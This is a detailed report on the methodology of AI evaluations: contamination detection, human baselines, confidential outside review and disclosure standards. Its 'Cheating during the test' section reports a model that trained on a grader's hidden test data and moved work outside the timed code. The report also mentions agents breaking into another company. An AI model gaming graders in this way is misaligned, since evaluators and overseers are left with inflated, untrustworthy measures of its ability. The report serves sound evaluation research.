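| Membership tests | Usually the probabilities the model gives to text | The questions look more familiar than others | Confuses familiarity with a difference in style or difficulty |
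| Order test | The same probabilities | The model trained on the published file | Misses single, shuffled or reworded copies |
| New or rewritten questions | The model's answers | The score overstates ability on similar questions | Misleads if the new questions are easier or harder |

All five also require the test itself. Keeping questions private, as Dyno does, makes contamination less likely but prevents outsiders from checking for it.

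### Searching the training data

Anthropic searched Mythos Preview's training data for CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts from scientific papers. It had filtered out the test's images, but most of the question-and-answer pairs remained. Their presence doesn't show that they raised the model's score.

A search of the training data can also raise a false alarm. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reading test built from Wikipedia passages, which overlaps with any training data that includes Wikipedia, even if the questions never leaked. Outsiders rarely have the data to search, and Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index that found no major developer adequately reporting the overlap between training and test data.

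Some test authors add a long random string to each file as a marker. Developers can then filter out documents that contain it, and outsiders can check whether a model recognises it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, consider specially planted data one of the few sound ways to prove that a model trained on someone's material. If an author picks a string at random from 1,000 candidates and publishes only that one, a model that never saw it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of rating it the most likely of the 1,000.

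### Membership tests

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) sets out the basic membership test, which uses queries to a model to decide whether a given record was in its training data. In large language models, a single record gives too weak a signal because many sentences are easy to predict even if the model never saw them. Newer methods therefore combine the signals from many records.

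*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three such methods on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. The table shows the 32 cases in which the model came from Pythia, a family of models with public training data, and each method received about as much text as a typical benchmark contains. The model had trained on the text in half of these cases.

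| Method | How it works | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Compares the suspect items with similar items the model has certainly not seen | 28 of 32 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Generates artificial text to serve as the unseen items | 12 of 32 |
| CoDeC | Checks whether showing the model one item from the set makes it less confident about another | 16 of 32 |

CoDeC flagged every case as contaminated, so it got half of them right. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference improved to 23 correct out of 32 when its text generator had far more material to learn from, but a benchmark doesn't contain that much.

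LLM Dataset Inference did well because the unseen items closely resembled the suspect ones. It did worse on OLMo 2, a more realistic model trained in several stages. It flagged the training portions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, in all three sizes of the model, although OLMo 2 had not trained on either. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that it detected differences in style or difficulty between each benchmark's training and test portions. The method also needs a lot of items. They used 250 suspect and 250 unseen items to combine the signals and generally at least 1,000 for the final test, while SecureBio's virology test has only 322 questions.

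Zhang and colleagues make the more basic objection that, to prove a model trained on certain data, one must show that the detection method rarely flags models that didn't. Measuring how often it does would require a copy of the model trained on everything except the disputed data. Outsiders don't know what else was in the training data, and retraining a large model is too expensive.

Later training can also hide evidence of contamination. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained a small model on half the questions from six maths and science tests, with worked answers. Its average score was 8.8 percentage points higher than with clean training. The best detection method then ranked a seen question above an unseen one 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

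Next, they briefly trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to other questions. This generally made the contamination harder to detect, but much of the score inflation remained. The model averaged 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for one trained only on clean data. In another experiment, they trained capable reasoning models on test questions as the last step. Scores rose considerably, yet most detection methods did little better than guessing, because the models also became more confident about similar questions they hadn't seen.

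A negative result can therefore mean either that the model is clean or that the method is weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for telling these apart. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest share of exposed questions that an audit can detect is approximately

2.486 ÷ (e√m)

Here m is the number of questions and e is the method's strength, which is the gap between the average signals from seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen questions' signals. With a strength of 0.5, an audit of 322 questions could detect contamination only if the model had seen at least 28% of them. If the auditor also has only 322 unseen questions for comparison, that minimum rises to 39%. These figures are rough, since the sample sizes that Shihab and colleagues calculated this way failed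 in all nine cases where they tried them.

To use the formula, an auditor must first measure e on questions known to be in the model's training data and on questions known not to be, which usually requires the developer's help. Without that measurement, readers can't tell how much contamination an audit that reports "no contamination found" could have missed.

### The order of the questions

Oren and colleagues designed a test that doesn't need unseen questions. The order of questions in a benchmark is usually arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the published file should not systematically assign its order a higher probability than other orders. The auditor measures the probability the model assigns to the questions in the published order, then repeats the measurement on many shuffled versions. If the published order gets a higher probability than each of 99 shuffled versions, the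 p-value is 1 in 100. A faster version of the test splits the file into sections and compares each section with shuffled copies of itself.

Oren and colleagues tested the method by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each included between one and 100 times. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In a follow-up, detection became reliable at about four copies.

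Missing even one copy of a test in the training data may matter. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports experiments with small models trained on web text and copies of a maths test. Even one copy lowered the models' prediction error below the lowest level that training on the clean text alone could reach. Further training on fresh data reduced the effect.

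When Oren and colleagues applied the order test to five public models and eight benchmarks, they found little evidence of contamination. The strongest result was a p-value of 0.001 for one model on one benchmark, which is borderline among almost 40 results. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same test on multilingual benchmarks and flagged almost every model it covered. Those models may have trained on the benchmarks, but the test can also give false positives when a file's order isn't arbitrary. If the file groups questions about the same passage, for instance, a model may assign that order a higher probability without having seen it. Oren and colleagues guarded against such false positives by also testing a medical model whose training data certainly didn't include the benchmarks.

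The order test is impossible if a company's service doesn't reveal the probability the model assigns to a given text. It also can't detect training on reworded questions.

### New and rewritten questions

An evaluator who can only query a model can check for contamination by writing new questions similar to the originals and seeing whether the model's score falls. In 2024, the data company Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of new school-level maths problems designed to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to about 8 points lower on the new problems, while many leading models scored about the same on both sets. ConStat, which Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev introduced the same year, compares a model's drop with the drops of other models to allow for differences in difficulty between the old and new questions. Shihab and colleagues note that ConStat estimates how much contamination inflated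 the score, not how many questions leaked.

Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 published questions and 70% on 200 new ones. The 10-point drop has a 95% margin of error of 8.4 points, so it is probably not due to chance. But the new questions may be harder. If models that finished training before the old questions were published also score lower on the new ones, by 4 points, the estimated inflation from contamination is only 6 points. Even if the 4-point figure is exact, the 95% interval for the inflation runs from −2.4 to 14.4 points, so the evaluator can no longer be confident that contamination raised the score. To have an 80% chance of detecting 6 points of inflation, the evaluator would need about 800 questions of each kind.

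If experts averaged 75% on the published questions, the model's 80% would put it 5 points ahead of them, but its corrected score of 74% would put it 1 point behind. An inflation too small for this test to confirm would be enough to change whether the model or the experts scored higher.

### Anthropic's checks on Mythos Preview

After finding CharXiv questions in the training data, Anthropic rewrote 100 of them by hand so that the correct answers changed. A question about the second-highest line on a chart might become one about the second-lowest. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview all scored higher on the new versions. Anthropic gives the scores only in a chart. *Section 6*, a web page that summarises this part of the system card, reports Mythos Preview's scores from that chart as 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the new versions.

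This is good evidence that the model wasn't mainly reciting memorised answers, since those would have been wrong on the new versions, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. If the two sets of 100 scores are independent, the rise of 1.9 points has a margin of error of about 10, so memorisation could have inflated the original score by up to about 8 points. Comparing each question with its new version would narrow the margin. If the paired scores had a correlation of 0.5, the largest plausible inflation would be about 5 points.

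All three models improved, which suggests that the new versions were slightly easier. If a model that hadn't trained on the original questions would have gained 5 points, Mythos Preview's gain of 1.9 would mean its original score was inflated by about 3 points. Testing such a model could settle this, but all three may have trained on the questions. Many of the new questions are also about the same charts, so the check can't detect whether a model had trained on the papers the charts came from.

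Mythos Preview scored 86.1% on the main test, against 61.5% for Opus 4.6. Even if Mythos Preview's score were inflated by 8 points, it would still lead by more than 16. But part of the lead may come from a change in grading. Anthropic had begun to show the grader each model's reasoning as well as its answer, which noticeably lowered Opus 4.6's score but hardly affected other models.

Anthropic checked for memorisation in both the new model's results and the baseline's on SWE-bench, a group of tests in which models fix real software problems. A Claude model compared each solution with the published one and estimated the likelihood that it was memorised. If any model's attempt at a problem looked suspicious, Anthropic removed that problem for all the models. At the reference setting, this filter removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each test and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by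 at most 3.5 points. The original leads on the three tests were 9.5 to 24.4 points, so memorisation of this kind can't explain them.

Anthropic calls it conservative to remove problems that the older models may have memorised. If anything, this could favour Mythos Preview, because it takes undeserved points away from the baseline. Removing them is still right, since a fair comparison requires both scores to be free of contamination.

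The result is less clear for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 83.7%. To estimate how many answers had leaked into the training data, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview without search tools or extended reasoning. It scored 24.0%, but some of its responses contained deduction. Among short responses, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorisation. That bound is almost five times Mythos Preview's 3.2-point lead, so the lead could disappear if Opus 4.6 had memorised far fewer answers. Running the same check on Opus 4.6 would help settle the question.

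Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a test based on images from exams and textbooks, because many of the images were in the training data and it couldn't write enough equivalent questions. It avoided contamination with the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after Mythos Preview's training data ended.

### Contamination of the baseline

Paid participants often use AI without permission. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of online workers did so when summarising scientific abstracts. They based this on the workers' keystrokes and a program that recognises AI-written text. In a later study, Veselovsky and other colleagues found that about 30% of workers used AI on a similar task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by only about half,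 so instructions alone aren't enough. The rates may not apply to expert baselines, because these workers were not biosecurity experts and summarising is an easy task to hand to a chatbot.

AI use among the controls in an uplift trial dilutes the measured effect, and AI use among experts distorts their baseline scores in a similar way. Suppose experts would average 20% on a test and a model scores 55%. If a third of the experts submit the model's answers, the whole group's average rises to about 32%. The model's lead falls from 35 points to about 23, and its score is about 1.7 times the expert average instead of 2.75 times.

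Copying can't raise the experts' average above the score of the model they copy from, so copying alone can't make that model appear to fall below the average. A threshold set at the best human score is much easier to distort, because a single participant who copies from a strong model can raise the threshold to that model's level. A model of the same ability would then seem only to match the best human.

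Evaluators have several ways to detect or prevent this, each with gaps:

- **Supervised sessions** are the strongest protection, especially on the evaluator's own computers. They are expensive, and busy specialists may refuse to attend.
- **Screen recordings** show what happens on one computer but not on a phone beside it.
- **Timing and keystrokes** can reveal a long answer that appears all at once. Someone who retypes an AI's answer slowly will look normal.
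- **Comparing old and new participants** can reveal a rise in scores after capable chatbots appeared, but better software or different recruitment could have the same effect.

The last check also needs many people. With 28 earlier and 29 later participants, a success rate of around 50% would have to change by about 26 percentage points to stand out from chance. The laboratory trial with 153 novices combined several kinds of protection, so it didn't rely on any one of them.

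Experts may also have seen the questions before, particularly if they helped to write or review them, or if the test is public and they can search the web. An evaluator can exclude contributors, ask participants which questions they recognise, and give them some newly written ones. If the experts scored lower on the new questions by more than a difference in difficulty explains, that would suggest the baseline is too high.

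Older and rival models can be contaminated too. Zarzecki and colleagues found signs of training on public benchmarks in most of the commercial model families they examined. Google's Gemma 3 was the exception on a set of school maths problems. Nobody outside the companies can confirm that the models were trained on the benchmarks, and the same methods had raised false alarms on other models. If the rivals were contaminated, a clean model would look weaker beside them than it is. In an index such as the ECI, rivals' inflated scores would also make a benchmark look easier than it is, so a clean model would get less credit for doing well on it.

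### Cheating during the test

A model with clean training data can still find the answers during an evaluation. One of Anthropic's AI research tasks asks the model to build a program that forecasts a series of measurements. Mythos Preview found the grader's test data and trained its program on it. In another task, which rewarded speeding up the training of a language model, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the part of the program that the grader timed. Anthropic had not seen either method before in these evaluations. It excluded the affected attempts, and people checked the highest-scoring attempts.

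Anthropic was stricter on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions that models could research on the web. It blocked sites known to discuss the questions and marked an answer wrong if the model had still found it in such a source. Evaluators have to decide whether to exclude an attempt that involved cheating or count it as a failure. If nobody notices the cheating, the attempt is counted as a success by default.

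Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed without cheating, 30 fail and 30 involve cheating. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator excludes those attempts and 70% if it counts as success. The 57% could be too high, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks that it can't solve otherwise, and the remaining attempts would then be on easier tasks than average.

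METR's June 2026 measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on this choice. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those attempts left out and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR found that time horizons doubled every 89 days for models since 2024, and at that pace the gap equals more than a year of progress. The two higher figures are far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

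Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring what a model accomplishes honestly. In a rule-out evaluation, it could give false reassurance, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Excluding cheating attempts is more consistent with how METR treated people, whose attempts it discarded if they used forbidden AI tools. But no scoring rule can show what the model would have done without the shortcut, so METR would have to close the loophole and rerun the tasks to find out.

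### Unequal access to a test

A developer can have an advantage over its rivals even if nobody cheats. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems that Epoch AI produced and mostly keeps private. OpenAI's role became widely known only in January 2025, the month after it announced a record score on the benchmark. Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI owned the problems it had commissioned and had access to most of them, including the solutions. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI also acknowledged that it should have been more open about the arrangement.

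In response, Epoch AI set aside about 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This allows a model's score on these problems to be compared with its score on the rest. But the comparison wouldn't reveal any advantage OpenAI gains over other developers from knowing what kinds of problems to expect.

The held-out set is also small. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the difference between its scores on 50 held-out problems and 250 others has a margin of error of 13 points. The comparison could expose a model that had memorised many of the solutions, but it would probably miss an advantage of 5 points.

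## Independent replication, outside review and disclosure

Anyone comparing a model's scores on held-out FrontierMath problems with its scores on the rest needs access to both sets of solutions. Other outside checks also depend on access, and they differ in which side of a comparison they can test.

### Four kinds of check

An outsider can recalculate a result from published data, run the model again, collect a new baseline, or review withheld evidence in confidence.

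| Check | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | Individual results, or at least averages and sample sizes | Arithmetic mistakes and sensitivity to the method of analysis | Mistakes in collecting the data |
| Re-running the model | The test and the same version of the model | Errors in the model's score | Errors in the baseline |
| A new baseline | The test and new participants | Noise, bias or mismatch in the old baseline | Errors that both studies share |
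| Confidential review | The withheld evidence and permission to publish conclusions | Misreported results and poorly designed questions | Anything the developer doesn't hand over |

Recalculating a result takes less work than other outside checks. Outsiders have refitted METR's time-horizon curves without the estimated tasks, but they can't recalculate Anthropic's slope ratio without the company's internal scores. Recalculation also doesn't check the data itself. If a playtester exaggerated the hours a task took, every new analysis using that task will include the exaggeration.

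Re-running a model can expose problems with how a developer ran a test. OpenAI gave its o3 model a version of the virology test with one right answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later ran both models on the harder select-all version. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, o3 then scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format may have hidden an improvement. SecureBio's experts took the select-all version, so the format also affects how the models compare with them. A score of 59% is 2.7 times the experts' average, while 44% is twice that average. OpenAI had used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method.

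Re-running the model can't correct an error in the experts' score. Suppose experts truly succeed at a task 45% of the time, a study of poorly motivated volunteers puts the figure at 35%, and a model succeeds 40% of the time. The developer reports that the model is 5 points ahead. If five other laboratories run the model and use the same 35% baseline, they will also find a lead of about 5 points. Their results will look like independent confirmation, although all six rely on the same wrong baseline and the model is really 5 points behind.

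Only new participants can reduce the baseline's sampling noise; more model runs can't, whichever laboratory does them. The number of participants needed depends mostly on the size of the gap between the model and people. If the model's score were exact, an evaluator would need nearly 800 experts to have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point gap in the example. For a gap of 35 points, like Mythos Preview's lead on the virology test, about 16 would be enough. But the new study has to change whatever may have biased the old one. If the first experts had too little time, another 16 with the same time limit would probably get similar scores.

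New measurements have already tested some assumed baselines. In Hong and colleagues' trial, far fewer control participants assembled DNA than expected, and METR has checked some of its estimates of task length against how long people later took.

### METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey

Outsiders can't easily repeat a survey or interviews, so confidential review is the main option when these are the evidence. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its tests of autonomy had mostly become too easy, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

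The human baseline in this survey was an entry-level (L4) researcher at Anthropic. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met this threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) draws on evidence that the public could not see:

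- the survey questions, with details of how Anthropic followed up on the answers
- an internal review of the risk report
- some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research
- details that Anthropic sent in correspondence, including capability-index results and examples of the model's mistakes

METR also used material from an earlier review. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and answered more than two dozen questions.

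This access exposed a mistake that readers of the risk report could not have found. Five of the 16 employees did not initially choose the lowest answer, "unlikely" (a chance below 50%). Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objects that Anthropic counted this missing response as a negative one. The correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR dropped the objection from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to fix the wording.

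The design of the survey was a bigger problem. The lowest option was "below 50%", so fifteen such answers could average anywhere from 0% to almost 50%, and they can't show that the risk is very low. METR recommends adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also suspects that the framing encouraged low answers. Employees read at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

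Anthropic had followed up only with the five employees whose answers implied a higher risk. If some of the other eleven had misunderstood the question in a way that understated the risk, nobody would have corrected them. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of the conversations and couldn't verify this. It also lacked the expertise to examine in depth the premise that AI research is a good early indicator for automation in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

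The table shows METR's verdict on the report's main claims.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
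| The risk would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR was uncertain about the second claim because AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. For example, AI might write all the code and run all the experiments while people chose the overall direction.

METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was not enough to support it, and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It was persuaded by other evidence, including its own evaluations and several months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR's evaluations include time horizons, which rely on an uncertain set of human completion times, so those times partly made up for a weak survey. The evidence from public use needs no human baseline, but it wasn't available when Anthropic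 released the model.

METR began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then, Anthropic had announced the more capable Mythos Preview, which the review doesn't cover.

A non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic remove sensitive information from METR's review and, because the two organisations were still piloting the process, veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions. It also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

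The section had no specific redactions for METR to assess, but it relied on internal tests, monitoring and survey details that Anthropic had left out. These omissions were a bigger obstacle for readers than redactions, and METR didn't assess whether the omissions were justified. Omissions can also be harder to notice than redactions, which show readers that something is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Reviewers could make the same kind of statement about evidence that a developer leaves out.

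### Outside access to newer models

METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, and METR later added it to its public time-horizon chart. Outside testers gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem. Rerunning that problem would check the model's result, but not the estimate of how long a person would need to solve it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues use Mythos Preview as an example of how limited outside checks remain. They acknowledge that Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and that UK AISI and a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute published independent evaluations. But Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk assessment and relied heavily on internal methods, so third parties couldn't reproduce the safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider Anthropic's disclosure the most cooperative by any developer at the time.

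Outside review of risk reports isn't automatic either. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August edition of Anthropic's report, notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of that edition but had not.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton responded with conditions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies then sought significant control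 over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets.

The companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but didn't seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A person familiar with earlier dealings said that information a company considers a trade secret may also be relevant to judging a model's risk. Anthropic's confidential interviews about the gains in Mythos Preview are an example.

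In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four research groups that would examine its internal models and test its safety features. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that their access varies. Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI may withhold information and will choose which employees Apollo can interview. OpenAI must approve in advance the models and documents Transluce uses and the researchers it speaks to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.

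A lack of time can limit an outside review as much as secrecy can. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated. They had six days on site and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story, adds that OpenAI changed the final report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data. The researchers said the main conclusions had not changed.

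### What STREAM asks about human baselines

Developers could make some confidential reviews unnecessary by describing their baselines more fully. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives partial credit for meeting a minimum and full credit for more detail.

| Item | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | How many there were and their qualifications, including experts' specific fields | How the evaluator recruited them, and any likely bias in the sample |
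| Results | Suitable summary statistics | A measure of uncertainty, the reason for choosing these statistics, and any important differences from the AI test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources, such as internet access | Incentives, time actually spent on a typical question, and any problems during the test |
| No human baseline: reason | Why one would be infeasible or uninformative | Supporting details, such as the estimated cost |
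| No human baseline: alternative | Another way to interpret the score | Why the alternative is useful, and its main uncertainties |

The developer has to include these details in its own report even if another organisation collected the baseline and published them elsewhere. This rule is especially useful for third-party baselines because readers would otherwise have to find the original study and work out whether the developer used the same version of the test.

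Anthropic's account of the Dyno task would satisfy only part of this list, since it leaves out the participants' tools and the uncertainty in the 75th percentile. Anthropic could describe the tools in a sentence and calculate the uncertainty from the individual scores.

STREAM accepts several alternatives to a human baseline. A developer whose model isn't among the most capable can compare it with one that is. Developers can also ask a panel of specialists, before the test, what score would worry them. STREAM warns that relying on other models may have a ratchet effect, in which each new model looks only slightly more capable than the last even as the models reach a dangerous level.

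Google DeepMind's report on its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of other Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti added expert scores to the same chart in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Gemini did better than the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But they note a mismatch on the virology test, where the experts had answered the select-all version and Gemini the easier single-answer version.

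Their audit also covered OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were satisfied at least partly, and 8 fully, by at least one report. Individual evaluations satisfied fewer criteria, and the best-documented one at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria in OpenAI's report, 11 of 23 in Anthropic's and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's. The reports also omitted different information. For the virology test, Google DeepMind's report was the only one to give confidence intervals and the only one to omit a human score.

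None of the three reports stated concretely what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Mowshowitz later asked the same question about Mythos 5.2. The audit covers only three reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and its authors think that reporting has become more detailed over time. All three authors also helped write STREAM, but they invited the companies to dispute the scores before publication.

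STREAM measures how well an evaluation is reported, not how good the evaluation is. A developer could get full credit for a weak baseline, such as one based on three tired students, if it described the baseline completely, and readers would then at least know how little weight to give the result.

### Weaker claims when access is narrower

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors make weaker claims when their evidence is too sensitive to publish. Their proposal covers papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Authors would list each safety claim, the material needed to evaluate it and one of three levels of access.

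| Level | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk of misuse or harm to security, privacy or legal interests | Everything needed to rerun the evaluation | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for reviewers, plus a public summary and reasons for redactions | Strong but qualified conclusions |
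| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public explanation of why the other levels are impossible | Context only, not a claim that a model is below a threshold |

The controlled level would probably suit Mythos Preview's result on the RNA task. Reviewers could examine the sequences and individual scores, then publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate. If Dyno refused even this review, Anthropic could still report that the model's average was above the 75th percentile, but the result couldn't support a claim that the model is below CB-2.

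Authors would also have to state which version of the model they tested, under what conditions and with what uncertainties. The paper's list of materials for public release includes prompts, code, grading rubrics and datasets, but it doesn't specifically mention the participants in a human baseline. Authors might therefore publish enough to rerun the model but not enough to check the people it is compared with. They would avoid this problem by also following STREAM's list.

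A panel of five to seven academics and government AI institute staff would review the most sensitive material, starting with no more than five papers a year. Members would serve three-year terms and withdraw from any case involving a collaborator from the past five years. These rules respond to the objection that companies could capture the panel, since few people are qualified and some have ties to the companies. The proposal also suggests that evaluators such as METR could host reviews. If a claim relied on METR's time horizons, the conference would need to choose a different host so that METR did not review its own baseline.

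Another objection is that companies can publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review makes it more credible, and that a company's unwillingness to allow even confidential review is informative. That answer is reasonable for research papers, but developers publish most of the comparisons discussed here in system cards, which don't go through NeurIPS. Developers or regulators would have to adopt the three levels for system cards.

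The paper cites the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford University, as evidence that voluntary disclosure isn't enough. According to the paper, companies averaged 40 points out of 100, and six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on disclosing information about their models. The index also found that no major developer adequately reports the overlap between training and test data.

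### What laws and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act sets legal obligations for companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice. The code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, according to *Best Practice* by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. External validity means that test results also hold in the real world.

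Reproducibility alone wouldn't guarantee a sound baseline, because a second laboratory could reproduce the model's score and compare it with the same faulty human score. The validity requirements are more relevant. If a company claims its model performs worse than experts, a regulator could ask whether the people the company tested represent those experts.

The network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, also advises outside evaluators. It recommends human or AI baselines where they suit the purpose of the test, and says that baselines "should themselves be statistically robust". But the guidance covers automated tests of models and leaves out trials of AI assistance, expert assessments and the interpretation of results. As a result, it doesn't specify how many experts to recruit or how to treat a control group that may have used AI.

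California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a developer promised in its framework to publish participant numbers and test conditions, that promise might therefore have legal force.

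Companies promise much less in their current frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Many commitments included phrases such as "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

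*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill introduced in July 2026 whose full title includes independent evaluation and reporting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outside auditors need "deep, secure access to non-public information" to evaluate developers' systems and verify their safety claims. For a human baseline, this could mean access to the participants' individual scores as well as the model's.

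### How much secrecy a baseline needs

Contamination and misuse are good reasons to keep test questions private. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows developers to give hazardous details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, instead of publishing them. That body then publicly confirms the relevant points.

Critics argue that developers can still publish much more than they do. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti suggest publishing one example question with the most sensitive parts removed, such as the name of a pathogen. This would show readers what the test is like, with far less risk of contamination than publishing every question.

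Secrecy is harder to justify for the human baseline than for the questions, because readers can check much of the baseline without seeing the questions.

| Detail | What readers could check | Main risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | The amount of sampling noise | Very little |
| Qualifications and recruitment | Whether the people fit the claim | Someone might identify participants in a small field |
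| Dates, tools, time and incentives | Whether people and models worked under similar conditions | Very little |
| Distribution of scores | Percentiles, and how close the threshold is to other scores | Someone might identify participants in a small group |
| Results for each question, without its text | Whether experts and models did well on the same questions | Someone might identify participants from their specialties |
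| Full questions and answers | Whether the test was fair and relevant | Contamination and misuse |

Privacy is the main concern for most of these details, and evaluators can often address it by grouping results. Dyno could report how many of its 57 participants scored in each range, with each range wide enough to include at least five people. It could also give separate counts for participants from before and after capable chatbots became available, without revealing any of the RNA sequences.

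Commercial reasons for secrecy are harder for outsiders to assess, because only the developer knows what a rival could learn from the details. But a rival seems unlikely to gain much from the answer options in Anthropic's staff survey. If Anthropic had published the full questionnaire with the results, any reader could have seen that the lowest available answer was "below 50%".
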